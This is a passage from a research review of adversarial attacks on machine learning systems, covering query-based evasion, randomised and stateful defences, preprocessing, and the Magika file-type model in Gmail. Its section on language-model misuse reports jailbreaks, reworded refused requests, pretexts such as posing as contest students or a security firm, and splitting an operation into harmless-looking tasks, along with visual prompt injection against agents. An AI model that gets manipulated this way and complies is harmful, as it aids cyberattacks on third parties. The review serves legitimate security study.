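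The remaining 19.1% of practitioners didn't answer. The attacks in most papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Few practitioners set a limit in that range, but an attacker can also use those methods wherever the limit is higher. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible on about 24% of the systems.

Over eight times as many systems were open to black-box evasion as to white-box evasion, so these figures don't support treating the two as equally unrealistic. They suggest that researchers should pay more attention to attacks that need very few queries, or none. The survey is limited, however, because it counted a hobby-sized model the same as a bank's fraud detector, relied on what practitioners knew about their own systems, and measured opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks.

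### Managing the risk without a robust model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make an economic case against robust models for most companies. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy that a company gives up by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. In their formula, the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets other inputs wrong. If all errors are equally expensive, the two models break even when

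$$(1-p)(1-A) + p = 1 - A + z, \quad \text{so} \quad z = pA.$$

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate on clean inputs and attacks make up 1% of all inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. This leaves out the computing needed for training, which Raff and colleagues say can be 100 to 1,000 times as much for a robust model.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. If a successful attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error, the condition becomes

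$$k\,p\,(A - z) = (1-p)\,z.$$

With $k = 10$ and the other numbers unchanged, the company could give up 8.7 percentage points of accuracy instead of 0.95. Raff and colleagues agree that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts. The formula also needs a value for $p$, which is hard to estimate because few companies know how often they are attacked.

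Raff and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures first, such as requiring a credit card to sign up, adding hand-written rules, or retraining the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. In a Chinese tax fraud worth $77 million, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past facial recognition. Raff and colleagues argue that in-person registration and cryptographic keys would have been a better defence than a more robust face classifier.

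Ordinary measures were less useful for the antivirus product Cylance. Outsiders studied the product, found strings of text that it treated as signs of a safe file, and added them to malware. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies for this. They also consider black-box evasion a realistic threat to the average company and white-box evasion impractical. Their argument is mainly about which defence to buy first, and it is compatible with black-box testing.

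### How people misuse language models

Reports from AI companies describe attackers who behave much like the phishers. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), by Google's threat intelligence group, describes government-backed hackers who tried to get forbidden help from Gemini. They reworded a refused request, sent it again, or used a publicly available jailbreak, a text meant to get a model to ignore its rules. These attempts failed, and Google saw no original or persistent attacks on the model itself. In November 2025, the same group reported that some users had more success by posing as students in a hacking contest.

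Anthropic described a similar approach that month in *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*. The hackers pretended to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

These reports support the claim that attackers prefer simple methods, but they cover only misuse that the companies noticed and chose to publish. Anthropic's case also suggests that Berlin's economic argument may not last. If building the tools is the expensive part of an attack, attacks become cheaper when a language model can do most of that work.

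### Why recorded attacks are rare

Attackers may be using the published methods without anyone noticing, easier methods may still work, or the published methods may be impractical against real systems. Researchers differ on what matters most. Apruzzese and colleagues emphasise easier methods, Raff and colleagues blame the difficulty of white-box attacks, and Grosse and colleagues suggest that low exposure may contribute.

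Public records miss some attacks. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found cases of evasion and poisoning that the media had not covered. In the later survey, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were too uninformative to use.

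Poor detection more plausibly explains the lack of observed transfer attacks than the lack of query-based ones, which usually leave a run of similar inputs in the target's logs. A company could search its logs for such runs, and finding none over a long period would be good evidence that nobody was using query-based attacks from a single account. To look for transfer attacks, it could audit a random sample of the inputs that its model confidently accepted. If an auditor found a doctored logo, investigators could subtract the genuine logo and check whether the difference matched the gradient signs of the detector or of popular public models.

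If attackers use neither method because easier ones work, they should change their behaviour when the easier ones stop working. A security company could test this by training its detector to handle blurred and cropped logos, then watching what phishers do next. Raff and colleagues expect adversarial examples to become the easiest route eventually if companies improve only their ordinary security, and an adversarial example was already the easiest route for the researchers who attacked Gmail. Nasr and colleagues also considered an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best, and who may therefore end up with an adversarial example without computing gradients.

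The claim that these attacks are impractical is most plausible for systems that monitor computer networks for intruders. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders are not meant to query these systems, and that the measurements they use constrain one another, so an attacker can't freely change one at a time. Simple changes made without feedback are more practical. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that many earlier studies ignored models that keep changing.

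A direct test of whether the published methods are impractical would give skilled attackers an outsider's access and a realistic budget, but forbid simpler tricks. If they failed against the live system, that would be evidence that the methods are impractical there. Bhagoji and colleagues' attack on Clarifai worked, so impracticality can't explain a lack of recorded attacks on that system. Facebook would be a harder target, because the attackers would have to avoid looking automated and work out why each post was blocked.

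## Whether defences that stop only black-box attacks hold up

Facebook's limits on rapid queries and its unclear responses would hamper a query-based attack without changing any of its classifiers. Researchers have designed defences to do the same, some by adding random noise so that attackers can't rely on the model's answers, and others by recording queries and looking for series of nearly identical ones. The operator of the image filter could add either kind without retraining the filter. The filter would still have adversarial examples, though, and someone with its parameters could still find them. Researchers therefore disagree about whether such a filter is safer or only harder to attack by the usual methods.

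### How noise misleads an attacker

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, point out that query-based attacks rely on each output belonging to exactly the picture the attacker sent. Their defence adds a little random noise to every picture before the model classifies it, so this no longer holds. They report that it stopped most of the eight attacks they tested, with almost no loss of accuracy.

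*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) describes the same idea. The model classifies $x + \nu v$ instead of the picture $x$, where $v$ is a fresh list of standard normal random numbers and $\nu$ sets the size of the noise. The operator can't tell which pictures come from an attacker, so it adds noise to all of them, and $\nu$ has to be small enough that ordinary pictures keep their labels.

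Small noise is enough because the attacker compares pictures that are almost identical. NES, for example, sends $x + \sigma u$ and $x - \sigma u$ and subtracts one score from the other. If $g$ is the true gradient and the changes are small, the attacker now gets

$$P(x + \sigma u + \nu v_1) - P(x - \sigma u + \nu v_2) \approx 2\sigma\, g\cdot u + \nu\, g\cdot(v_1 - v_2).$$

The first term on the right is the signal the attacker wants, and the second is noise. Their typical sizes are $2\sigma\lVert g\rVert$ and $\sqrt{2}\,\nu\lVert g\rVert$. Ilyas and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.001$. With $\nu = 0.02$, a typical change of 5 on the 0–255 scale, the noise is about 14 times as large as the signal.

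The attacker can take larger steps to strengthen the signal, but the slope over a long step may differ from the slope at the original picture. The attacker can also repeat each query and average the answers.

### What averaging costs

Suppose that the noise shifts each answer by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, independently each time. The variance of the average of $k$ answers is

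$$\frac{1}{k^2}\,(s^2 + \dots + s^2) = \frac{k s^2}{k^2} = \frac{s^2}{k},$$

so its standard deviation is $s/\sqrt{k}$. Averaging 100 answers makes the result only ten times as precise.

In the NES example, the attacker would have to send each query 200 times to bring the noise down to the size of the signal, which would raise the median attack from 11,550 queries to 2.3 million. Trying more random directions instead of repeating old ones has a similar effect, because the noise also averages out across directions. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of queries needed for the same precision, but the attack remains possible.

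### Noise near the decision boundary

When the site returns only a label, noise matters most near the decision boundary, where a small change can flip the label. In the earlier binary search by hand, the label flipped at $\alpha = 0.37$ and the third query was at 0.375. If noise had made the site wrongly block that picture, the search would have moved to the interval from 0.375 to 0.5 and ended at 0.375.

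HopSkipJump needs a boundary point far more precise than an error of 0.005 allows, and its next steps are so small that noise makes the answers almost random. If each answer is right 51% of the time, the attacker has to repeat a query nearly 7,000 times for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

In *Closing the Gap* (2024), Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues limit the side effects of noise by adding it only when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. At the boundary between two classes, both are equally likely, so neither can have a probability above one half. When they blended a picture of a cat into one of a bird, the classifier's confidence in "cat" fell from 98% to 44%, at which point "bird" was equally likely. Most ordinary pictures get a confident answer, so the defence adds no noise to them.

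They tested this on CIFAR-10 with PopSkipJump, a version of HopSkipJump designed for noisy answers. The attacker had 20,000 queries per picture.

| Noise level $\nu$ | Pictures that get noise | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | all | 94% | 53% |
| 0.05 | all | 82% | 71% |
| 0.07 | all | 65% | 60% |
| 0.05 | those with confidence below 0.8 | 94% | 59% |

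Selective noise kept accuracy on ordinary pictures at 94% and did slightly better under attack than weak noise added to every picture. But the test under attack used only 100 pictures, so a difference of six points could easily be chance. The larger differences show a trade-off between protection and ordinary accuracy. Noise of 0.05 on every picture gave the best result under attack, but it raised the error rate on ordinary pictures from 5% to 18%.

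### How randomised defences do in tests

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran many attacks on the same set of defences, including some attacks that the defences' designers had not claimed to stop. They found that randomised defences generally resisted query-based attacks better than the others did, which they attribute to unreliable gradient estimates. One of these defences, random self-ensemble, adds noise inside the network and averages several predictions. The table compares random self-ensemble with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and at most 20,000 queries for the score-based attacks.

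| Attack | Ordinary model | Random self-ensemble | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, score-based | 0.0% | 79.7% | 65.5% |
| NATTACK, score-based | 0.0% | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| BIM, transferred from another model | 70.3% | 60.0% | 70.2% |
| BIM, white-box | 0.0% | 23.5% | 48.3% |

A tester who used only NES would have chosen the randomised model, but the two defences tied against NATTACK. NATTACK learns a distribution around the picture from which a random sample is likely to fool the model, and it doesn't estimate a gradient. The randomised model also did worse than the ordinary one against transferred examples, partly because it was less accurate to begin with.

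The lead over adversarial training also disappeared when the attacker expected noise. Zimmer and colleagues ran PopSkipJump on the same kind of randomised model and on an adversarially trained one. The randomised model's accuracy fell to 20%, while the adversarially trained model kept 83%. The researchers' perturbation budget was looser than the one in the benchmark, so the 20% isn't directly comparable with the 79.7% reported there.

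In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues doubt defences that alter inputs at random, partly because many of them are not very random. Other researchers had broken five of these defences with white-box attacks that averaged the gradient over many random draws. Gao and colleagues left out the averaging, took more or smaller steps, and still succeeded on at least 96% of pictures.

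The other reason is that a model trained to cope with the noise loses the protection. They show this with a toy problem in which each input is a single number. The two classes are centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier goes by the sign. The defence adds a random number with mean 1. With a variance of 1 for the added number and an attacker who can shift each input by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

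| Classifier | Right without an attack | Right under attack | Share of right answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Random number added | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Classifier retrained on the altered inputs | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Retrained, with a majority vote over many draws | 84% | 69% | 82% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the noise helps at first but the benefit shrinks as the operator recovers the lost accuracy. The second-to-last column shows that the classifier with noise gives fewer right answers under attack than the one without. It seems more robust only because it already gets the fragile cases wrong before the attack. Gao and colleagues also found this pattern with real photographs. When they retrained a model behind a set of random image transformations, its accuracy rose above 90%, and white-box attacks on it then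 succeeded nearly every time.

They do accept that random alterations hinder an attacker who knows little about them and can send few queries, which describes the uploader fairly well. But an uploader who trains a surrogate avoids much of the problem, because training doesn't depend on tiny differences between answers. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) attacked nine defences, four of which altered inputs at random, using surrogates trained on each defence's own labels. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended model.

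### Looking for near-copies

Search algorithms have to send many similar pictures, and Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed watching for this. (Steven Chen is a different person from the Chens behind ZOO, HopSkipJump and RayS.) Their defence keeps each user's recent queries and compares every new one with them. A small neural network $E$ first turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers. They trained it to give similar lists for a picture and a rotated, cropped or brightened copy, which can differ greatly pixel by pixel. The detector then finds the 50 earlier queries $q_1, \dots, q_{50}$ closest to the new query $q$ and flags $q$ if the average distance is below a threshold $\tau$:

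$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} \lVert E(q) - E(q_i)\rVert_2 < \tau.$$

The value of $\tau$ was chosen so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if users sent them in random order. When the detector flags a query, the operator closes the account that sent it and clears the account's record.

The Boundary Attack needed an average of 14,720 queries to produce one adversarial example and set off the detector 288 times. Label-only NES set it off 6,377 times in 325,200 queries. Both attacks were detected once every 51 queries, the highest rate possible, because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison.

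Chen and colleagues tried to get past their own defence by disguising the queries. Their most successful disguise worked on 76% of pictures but still set off the detector 97 times for each adversarial picture. A simpler detector that compared pixels would have caught it only 12 times. They estimated that an attacker who wanted to avoid every detection would pay about $1,500 for one adversarial picture at Google's prices, compared with $20 without the defence.

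Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, object that closing accounts doesn't stop someone who has many. An attacker who carried on from new accounts beat the earlier defence between 78% and 100% of the time, because it cleared its record after each detection and so flagged less than 2% of the queries. Blacklight instead compares each query with those from all users and rejects any that match:

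1. Round every colour value to a multiple of 50, so that most small changes disappear.
2. Slide a window along the list of values and convert each stretch of 20 or 50 values into a hash, a number that changes completely if anything in the stretch changes. A small CIFAR-10 picture gives 3,053 hashes.
3. Keep the 50 highest hashes as the picture's fingerprint. A secret random value goes into every hash, so an attacker can't work out which stretches will count.
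4. Reject the picture if more than 25 of its 50 hashes match those of any one earlier picture.

Two pictures that share 90% of their stretches will almost certainly share more than 25 hashes, while two unrelated photographs share hardly any. In tests on four datasets, Blacklight detected five different attacks in every run. It usually needed between two and seven queries to detect an attack, though it needed up to 48 for the Boundary Attack. When Blacklight rejected the matching queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

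Those tests used a small perturbation budget. Blacklight missed 45% of HopSkipJump attacks on CIFAR-10 when they had three times that budget. This weakness matters for the image filter because visible noise may not bother the uploader. Lowering the threshold from 25 matches to 15 let Li and colleagues catch 70% of these attacks, but it raised the false-alarm rate from almost zero to 0.74%.

### False alarms and later tests

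At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a site that receives a million pictures a day would reject 1,000 innocent ones. Both teams measured the rate on collections of mostly unrelated pictures, but real users upload several shots of the same birthday cake, or crop a photograph and post it again. Rejecting a single picture is still a milder mistake than closing an account.

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues showed that false alarms are hard to avoid. The detector treats two pictures as similar if they are closer than some threshold. A looser threshold catches more attack queries but also catches more pairs of innocent pictures. They proved an upper limit on the detection rate that falls as the operator allows fewer false alarms, and tested Blacklight and a similar system on up to a million pictures.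 At every setting, catching more attack queries meant more false alarms, and the trade-off got worse as the attacker's queries moved further apart.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reported that attackers could defeat stateful defences by adapting to them. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reported a similar result for Blacklight, one of these defences, which failed to stop an adapted version of the paper's new attack. Blacklight still detected at least 95% of the runs of each existing attack in the comparison, so it remains effective against someone who downloads a standard attack and runs it unchanged.

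The newest proposal also looks at the order of the answers. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, note that older detectors may mistake the many near-identical frames from a security camera for an attack. The scores for these frames should vary independently, but in an attack they are related because the attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers. Their system first picks out similar queries and then checks their scores for this dependence. In their tests, it detected all the attacks with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier system. They also report that it withstood an adaptive attack that had caused problems for earlier systems.

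The 6% false-alarm rate applies to whole series of queries, so it isn't comparable with Blacklight's 0.1%. It could still be too high for a large site. If one series in a thousand came from an attacker and the rate held for ordinary traffic, the system would raise about 60 false alarms for each real attack. The adaptive attack also predates the defence. Re-tests of other defences have often broken them only with attacks designed for the particular defence. Here, such an attack would also have to hide the dependence between scores.

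### Higher costs or false assurance

The argument for these defences is that an attacker has to pay for every query and may give up if the attack takes too long. Practical security often works this way, and Carlini himself has defended the approach. He and his co-authors on the 2019 detector wrote that researchers should study black-box defences more because white-box ones had proved elusive. Many researchers have done so, and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* continues the work on score-based attacks. In *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) propose a defence for systems that watch computer networks for intruders, which slightly alters the measurements an attacker seems to be probing. They argue that real attackers rarely see a model's internals.

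Monitoring queries to the defended system may miss an attacker who doesn't need to send any. An adversarial example transferred from another model arrives as a single upload, so a query monitor has no earlier queries to compare it with. Bhagoji and colleagues' attacker develops the picture as a customer of the company that supplies the website's filter. Those queries never reach the website, so the supplier would have to monitor them. An attacker who obtains the model's parameters also needs no queries.

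Chen and colleagues acknowledged these gaps and tried to close the first by adding a form of adversarial training to their detector. This reduced the success rate of one transfer attack from 59% to 16%, but the classifier's error rate on unaltered pictures rose from 7.8% to 14.6%. They also note that neither defence stops an attacker who keeps submitting unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, which would take about 13 tries against their 92% accurate classifier.

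The argument for making attacks harder is convincing when the operator claims only that, say, an uploader with 1,000 queries will fail, and has tested the claim with attacks designed to account for the noise or the monitor. It doesn't support a claim that the filter is robust. The operator should expect the protection to weaken, as Blacklight's did within three years, and needs a plan for when someone publishes a better attack. A query monitor also offers no protection against the rare accidents that matter for self-driving cars, because conditions such as bad weather can cause an error without a series of near-identical queries beforehand.

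## Whether to test the model or the whole system

Random noise and query monitors change what surrounds a classifier without changing the classifier itself. So do many ordinary parts of a website that were not added for security. The site with the image filter has to shrink most photographs because its classifier accepts only one size, and it may also crop and compress them. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) pointed out that earlier papers on black-box attacks typically assumed a target with no such steps. Testing only the classifier could therefore make the site look easier or harder to fool than it is.

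### What resizing does to an attack

Sitawarin and colleagues measured the effect by running four label-only attacks, including the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, on an ImageNet classifier, with 5,000 queries per picture for each attack. Against the classifier alone, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples at an average $\ell_2$ distance of 3.7 from the original. They then added a single preprocessor (a step that alters each input before the model receives it), which shrank pictures from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224. With its standard settings, HopSkipJump then found adversarial examples at an average distance of 28.5, over seven times as far away.

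The attack does worse because many different pictures become the same picture after processing. The simplest kind of resizing keeps one pixel from each small block and discards the rest. Resizing a picture this way from 1,024 to 224 pixels on a side keeps about one pixel in 21. HopSkipJump has no information about which pixels are kept, so it spreads its changes over all of them, and about 95% of the changed pixels never reach the classifier. The attack also wastes queries. It compares the classifier's answers to nearly identical pictures, and if two of these differ only in discarded pixels, the classifier receives the same input twice.

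Rounding and compression waste queries in a similar way. A system that stores each colour value in 4 bits has only 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the scale from 0 to 255. This erases most of the tiny steps HopSkipJump takes to find its direction.

### How much distortion goes to waste

Cropping is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose that the system cuts a picture of 256 by 256 pixels down to 224 by 224, and that the attack changes every colour value by about the same amount $d$. The whole change covers $3 \times 256^2$ values, but only $3 \times 224^2$ of them survive. The ratio of the two $\ell_2$ distances is

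$$\frac{d\sqrt{3 \times 256^2}}{d\sqrt{3 \times 224^2}} = \frac{256}{224} \approx 1.14.$$

The crop removes 23% of the image's area, but distance grows only with the square root of the number of changed values, so an attacker who doesn't know about the crop should end up about 14% further from the original than necessary. Sitawarin and colleagues measured between 8% and 16%, depending on the attack.

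The same reasoning predicts a ratio of 1,024/224, or about 4.6, for the simplest kind of resizing. After the researchers tuned each attack's settings, the measured ratios were between 4.3 and 4.7. For HopSkipJump, tuning reduced the distance from 28.5 to 16.5, so nearly half of the gap between 3.7 and 28.5 came from settings that didn't suit large pictures. The rest came from the discarded pixels.

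The $\ell_2$ distance also makes resizing seem more protective than it is when judged by how the picture looks. A distance of 16.5 over the large picture's 3.1 million values is a typical change of about 2.4 per value on the scale from 0 to 255. The tuned attack's distance of 3.6 on the bare classifier is also about 2.4 per value, because the small picture has only 150,528 values. If the uploader cares only about how the picture looks, this resizing step barely hinders the attack.

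### An attacker who allows for the processing

Sitawarin and colleagues next designed attacks for someone who knows the preprocessor $t$. With cropping or resizing, the attacker can run any label-only attack on a picture that already has the classifier's size, so that every pixel counts. The result, $x'_{\text{small}}$, fools the classifier, but the attacker wants a full-size picture. The last step is to find the one closest to the original $x$ that the system will turn into $x'_{\text{small}}$:

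$$\min_{z}\ \lVert z - x \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad t(z) = x'_{\text{small}}.$$

For cropping, this just means putting the original border back. For resizing, it has an exact solution from linear algebra.

This doesn't work for rounding or compression, where the processed picture can take only certain values. In those cases the attacker processes each test picture before sending it, and replaces the random direction $u_b$ in HopSkipJump's average with the change that remains after processing, $t(z + r u_b) - t(z)$, rescaled to length 1. The average then contains only changes that reached the classifier.

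The table gives the average $\ell_2$ distance for untargeted HopSkipJump with the best settings found. A smaller number means a better attack.

| Preprocessing | Ordinary attack | Attack that allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, averaging neighbours | 25.5 | 6.0 |
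| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

The JPEG result is the strongest evidence against testing a system with an unmodified attack. The pictures were the same size with and without compression, so size doesn't explain the difference in distance. An operator who tried only ordinary HopSkipJump would have concluded that compression made the classifier about two and a half times as hard to fool. But with compression, the adapted attack needed less than half the distance required to fool the classifier without it.

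An attacker who knows the preprocessor can do as well against cropping and the simplest resizing as against the model alone, but this is not always true of other preprocessors. When the system averages neighbouring pixels, the attacker has to change several of them to change one pixel in the resized image. If four pixels count equally, shifting their average by $d$ means changing all four by $d$, which doubles the $\ell_2$ distance. Against compression by a neural network, adapting the attack reduced the distance for one model only from 25.1 to 15.8.

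Websites also tend to apply several preprocessing steps in a row. With resizing, cropping and JPEG compression together, the figure for the best targeted attack fell from 283 to 154. Even 154 means a typical change of 22 per colour value, which most people would notice, so this combination did protect the classifier from a targeted attack with 5,000 queries.

Using more queries doesn't make up for not knowing the processing. In tests of up to 50,000 queries, the ordinary attack stopped improving after about 10,000 and never caught up with the adapted one. The choice of algorithm also mattered less than accounting for the processing. Against simple resizing, the weakest untargeted attack that accounted for it reached a distance of 5.8, compared with 16.5 for the strongest that didn't.

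### Finding out what the system does to a picture

An outsider usually has to discover the preprocessor, and Sitawarin and colleagues showed how to do it from labels alone. The attacker first finds two pictures that differ by a single step in one colour value but get different labels. A binary search like the one worked out earlier finds them in about 40 queries. The attacker then guesses a preprocessor, such as a resize to 224 pixels, and alters both pictures in ways that this resize would erase. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same two inputs as before and neither label changes. If it is wrong, some of the alterations reach the classifier, and at least one label will probably flip because the two pictures lie on the decision boundary.

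They tried this on image classifiers that the company Hugging Face hosts online, where they could check their answers against the published settings. Finding the size of a crop took 52 queries on average, and finding the quality setting of JPEG compression took 70. Finding the size to which pictures were resized took 632 queries when the attacker considered every size from 200 to 800 pixels, but only 49 when the attacker tried just the sizes that developers commonly use. The attacker has to find these settings only once for each system and can then use them for every picture.

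The method requires that the system always give the same answer to the same picture and that the attacker's guesses include the true preprocessor. It would be much harder to use on a site like Facebook, where the response to a blocked post may vary. But when a tester reports that a live system withstood a standard attack, the attack may have failed only because the tester missed a resizing step.

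Wasted queries can't fully explain why attacks get weaker, because transfer attacks, which send no queries, get weaker too. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that they did worse when the target resized and cropped its inputs as usual, steps that many earlier tests had left out. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which can blur the fine pattern that the attacker worked out on a surrogate model.

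*Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The researchers worked out how several OpenAI and Anthropic models process an image using only the models' answers, and estimated that a small version of the test would cost between $10 and $50. They then accounted for that processing in a transfer attack on two older models. The success rate rose from 78.5% to 86.5% on GPT-4o and from 13.5% to 18.5% on Claude 3.7. These gains are smaller than those on the resized ImageNet classifier, though each attack also had to avoid fooling the other company's model, which may have lowered its success rate.

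### When the processing causes the failure

Preprocessing can also give a system a weakness that its model lacks. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker makes a large picture that turns into a different picture when the system shrinks it. A person sees the large picture, but the classifier receives the small one. Even if the classifier labels the small picture correctly, the system gets the large one wrong. Neither a white-box nor a black-box test of the classifier alone could find this weakness. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) described preprocessing as a critical point that earlier work had overlooked.

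How much harm an attack on a model does depends on the rest of the system. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested pictures containing instructions that a vision-language model can read only when the picture shrinks. Across four commercial models, the model picked up the instruction from the small version but not the full-size one in 58.75% of cases when pictures were shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, a deliberately extreme setting. At 336 by 336 pixels, the rate was 5.6%. When the pictures were put on web pages for an AI agent to use, only about 4% of attempts changed what the agent did.

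An agent can read an instruction without acting on it, so reporting only the model's result would have greatly overstated the danger to the agent's user. In Gmail, by contrast, one model's seemingly harmless mistake led to a failure of the service.

### How Gmail came to depend on a file-type model

*Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) explains that Gmail handles hundreds of billions of files a week, so running every specialised scanner, such as the one for Microsoft Office documents, on each file would take too much computing. The system therefore has to decide which scanner each file needs. The file's name is a poor guide because the sender can change it, and older tools rely on hand-written rules that can fail when someone adds a space to a line of code.

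Magika is a small neural network that identifies a file's type from 1,536 of its bytes. It scored 99% on a standard measure of accuracy across 113 file types, 12 percentage points better than the best older tool on the types that both supported. Fratantonio and colleagues estimated that each day it sends the Office scanners several million files that they would otherwise have missed. Adding Magika therefore made Gmail better at catching malware whose makers had not planned for Magika.

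Its developers also warned that attackers could use the public model to find small changes that would mislead it, and that making it resistant would take significant work. Seven of them later tested this with Carlini and two other researchers in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*.

Calling a PDF a Windows program does no damage by itself. It matters because the choice of scanner depends on it. Let $r$ be the share of malicious files that an attacker gets sent to the wrong scanner, $w$ the share of those that the wrong scanner misses, and $q$ the share that the right scanner misses. The share that gets through is

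$$r w + (1 - r) q.$$

As an invented example, suppose the right scanner misses 5% of the attacker's files and the wrong one misses 80%. If the attacker can misroute 90% of the files, the share that gets through rises from 5% to 72.5%. If every scanner were equally good at every type of file, the two miss rates would be equal and fooling the router would gain the attacker nothing. A test of Magika alone measures how easily the router makes mistakes, but does not measure either miss rate.

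### A closed service with a public part

An attacker could run a white-box attack on one component of Gmail's malware system, even though the whole system seems suited to a black-box test because nobody outside Google can download it. Gmail used the public version of Magika, so the attacker could develop the attack on their own computer and send Gmail only the finished file.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish this white-box threat from query attacks on the live system and transfer attacks from surrogates, both of which remain possible when the company keeps the deployed parameters secret. Most of their work on defences deals with transfer attacks, because publishing a version of the model helps attackers most with these.

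The white-box attack had to change 13 bytes to misroute 90% of files. That is a tiny part of a file of several megabytes, but just under 1% of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads. As with the picture that shrank from 1,024 to 224 pixels, most of the file never reaches the model. The image attackers wasted effort on the ignored part, whereas an attacker with Magika's code knows which bytes the model reads.

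The researchers got the Gmail team's permission before trying the attack on the live service. Gmail delivered the malicious attachment to them, and it opened normally on a computer running Ubuntu Linux. Other computers might not have recognised the file, because the attack depended on removing the extension from its name. The recipient's computer is therefore also part of the system that an attacker has to get past.

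### The defences that failed and the one Google deployed

Nasr and colleagues worked with the Gmail team to try to make the private model different enough from the public one that attacks would no longer transfer. They assumed that the attacker knew the defence, except for its secret settings, and could train many surrogates.

| Change to the private model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Retraining with different random numbers | One surrogate fooled it 35% of the time with ten changed bytes; using more surrogates brought the rate close to that of the white-box attack |
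| Reading different parts of the file | Over 90% success for an attacker with many surrogates |
| Adversarial training against ten changed bytes | Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97%, and larger changes still worked |
| Scrambling the bytes with a secret key | About 20% success with 50 changed bytes |

Choosing which parts of a file the model reads is a hidden preprocessing step, and it failed for much the same reason as hidden resizing. An attacker could send probe files, move their contents around, and use the changes in classification to narrow down which parts the model was reading. This made suitable surrogates easier to train.

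The last defence, which Google put into Gmail, also hides the preprocessing but has far too many possible settings for an attacker to try them all. It divides the bytes that Magika reads into blocks of 16 and scrambles each block with one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. The model trains on the scrambled bytes. A change designed for a surrogate with a different key becomes a different and mostly useless change when the private model's key scrambles it. One round leaves enough of each file type's patterns for the model to learn, while further rounds reduce its accuracy considerably. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

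The study's main comparison overstates the effect of scrambling alone. An attacker with the deployed parameters reached 90% success with 13 bytes, while one without them reached 20% with 50 bytes, so part of the drop comes from keeping the new parameters private. But this part is small against a determined attacker, since scrambling still made a large difference in the retraining test, where the attacker trained 512 surrogates with different keys.

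This defence works only against transfer attacks. Nasr and colleagues say that an attacker could still succeed with the private parameters, or with a large budget for searching the live system directly. The key only partly meets Kerckhoffs' condition for a secret, because replacing it after a leak means retraining the model. Fratantonio and colleagues needed almost seven days on one graphics card to train the first version of Magika, which is manageable for Google but much slower than changing a password.

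Google deployed the fix before the researchers published, and the researchers share their attack code only with universities that ask for it. The fix protects Gmail but not everyone who uses the public version. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reported over a million downloads a month, and the *Magika* project page lists VirusTotal and abuse.ch, two services that malware analysts use, among its adopters. If a company uses the public model to route files in its own scanner, attackers have that model's parameters, as they once did with Gmail.

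### Testing the whole system

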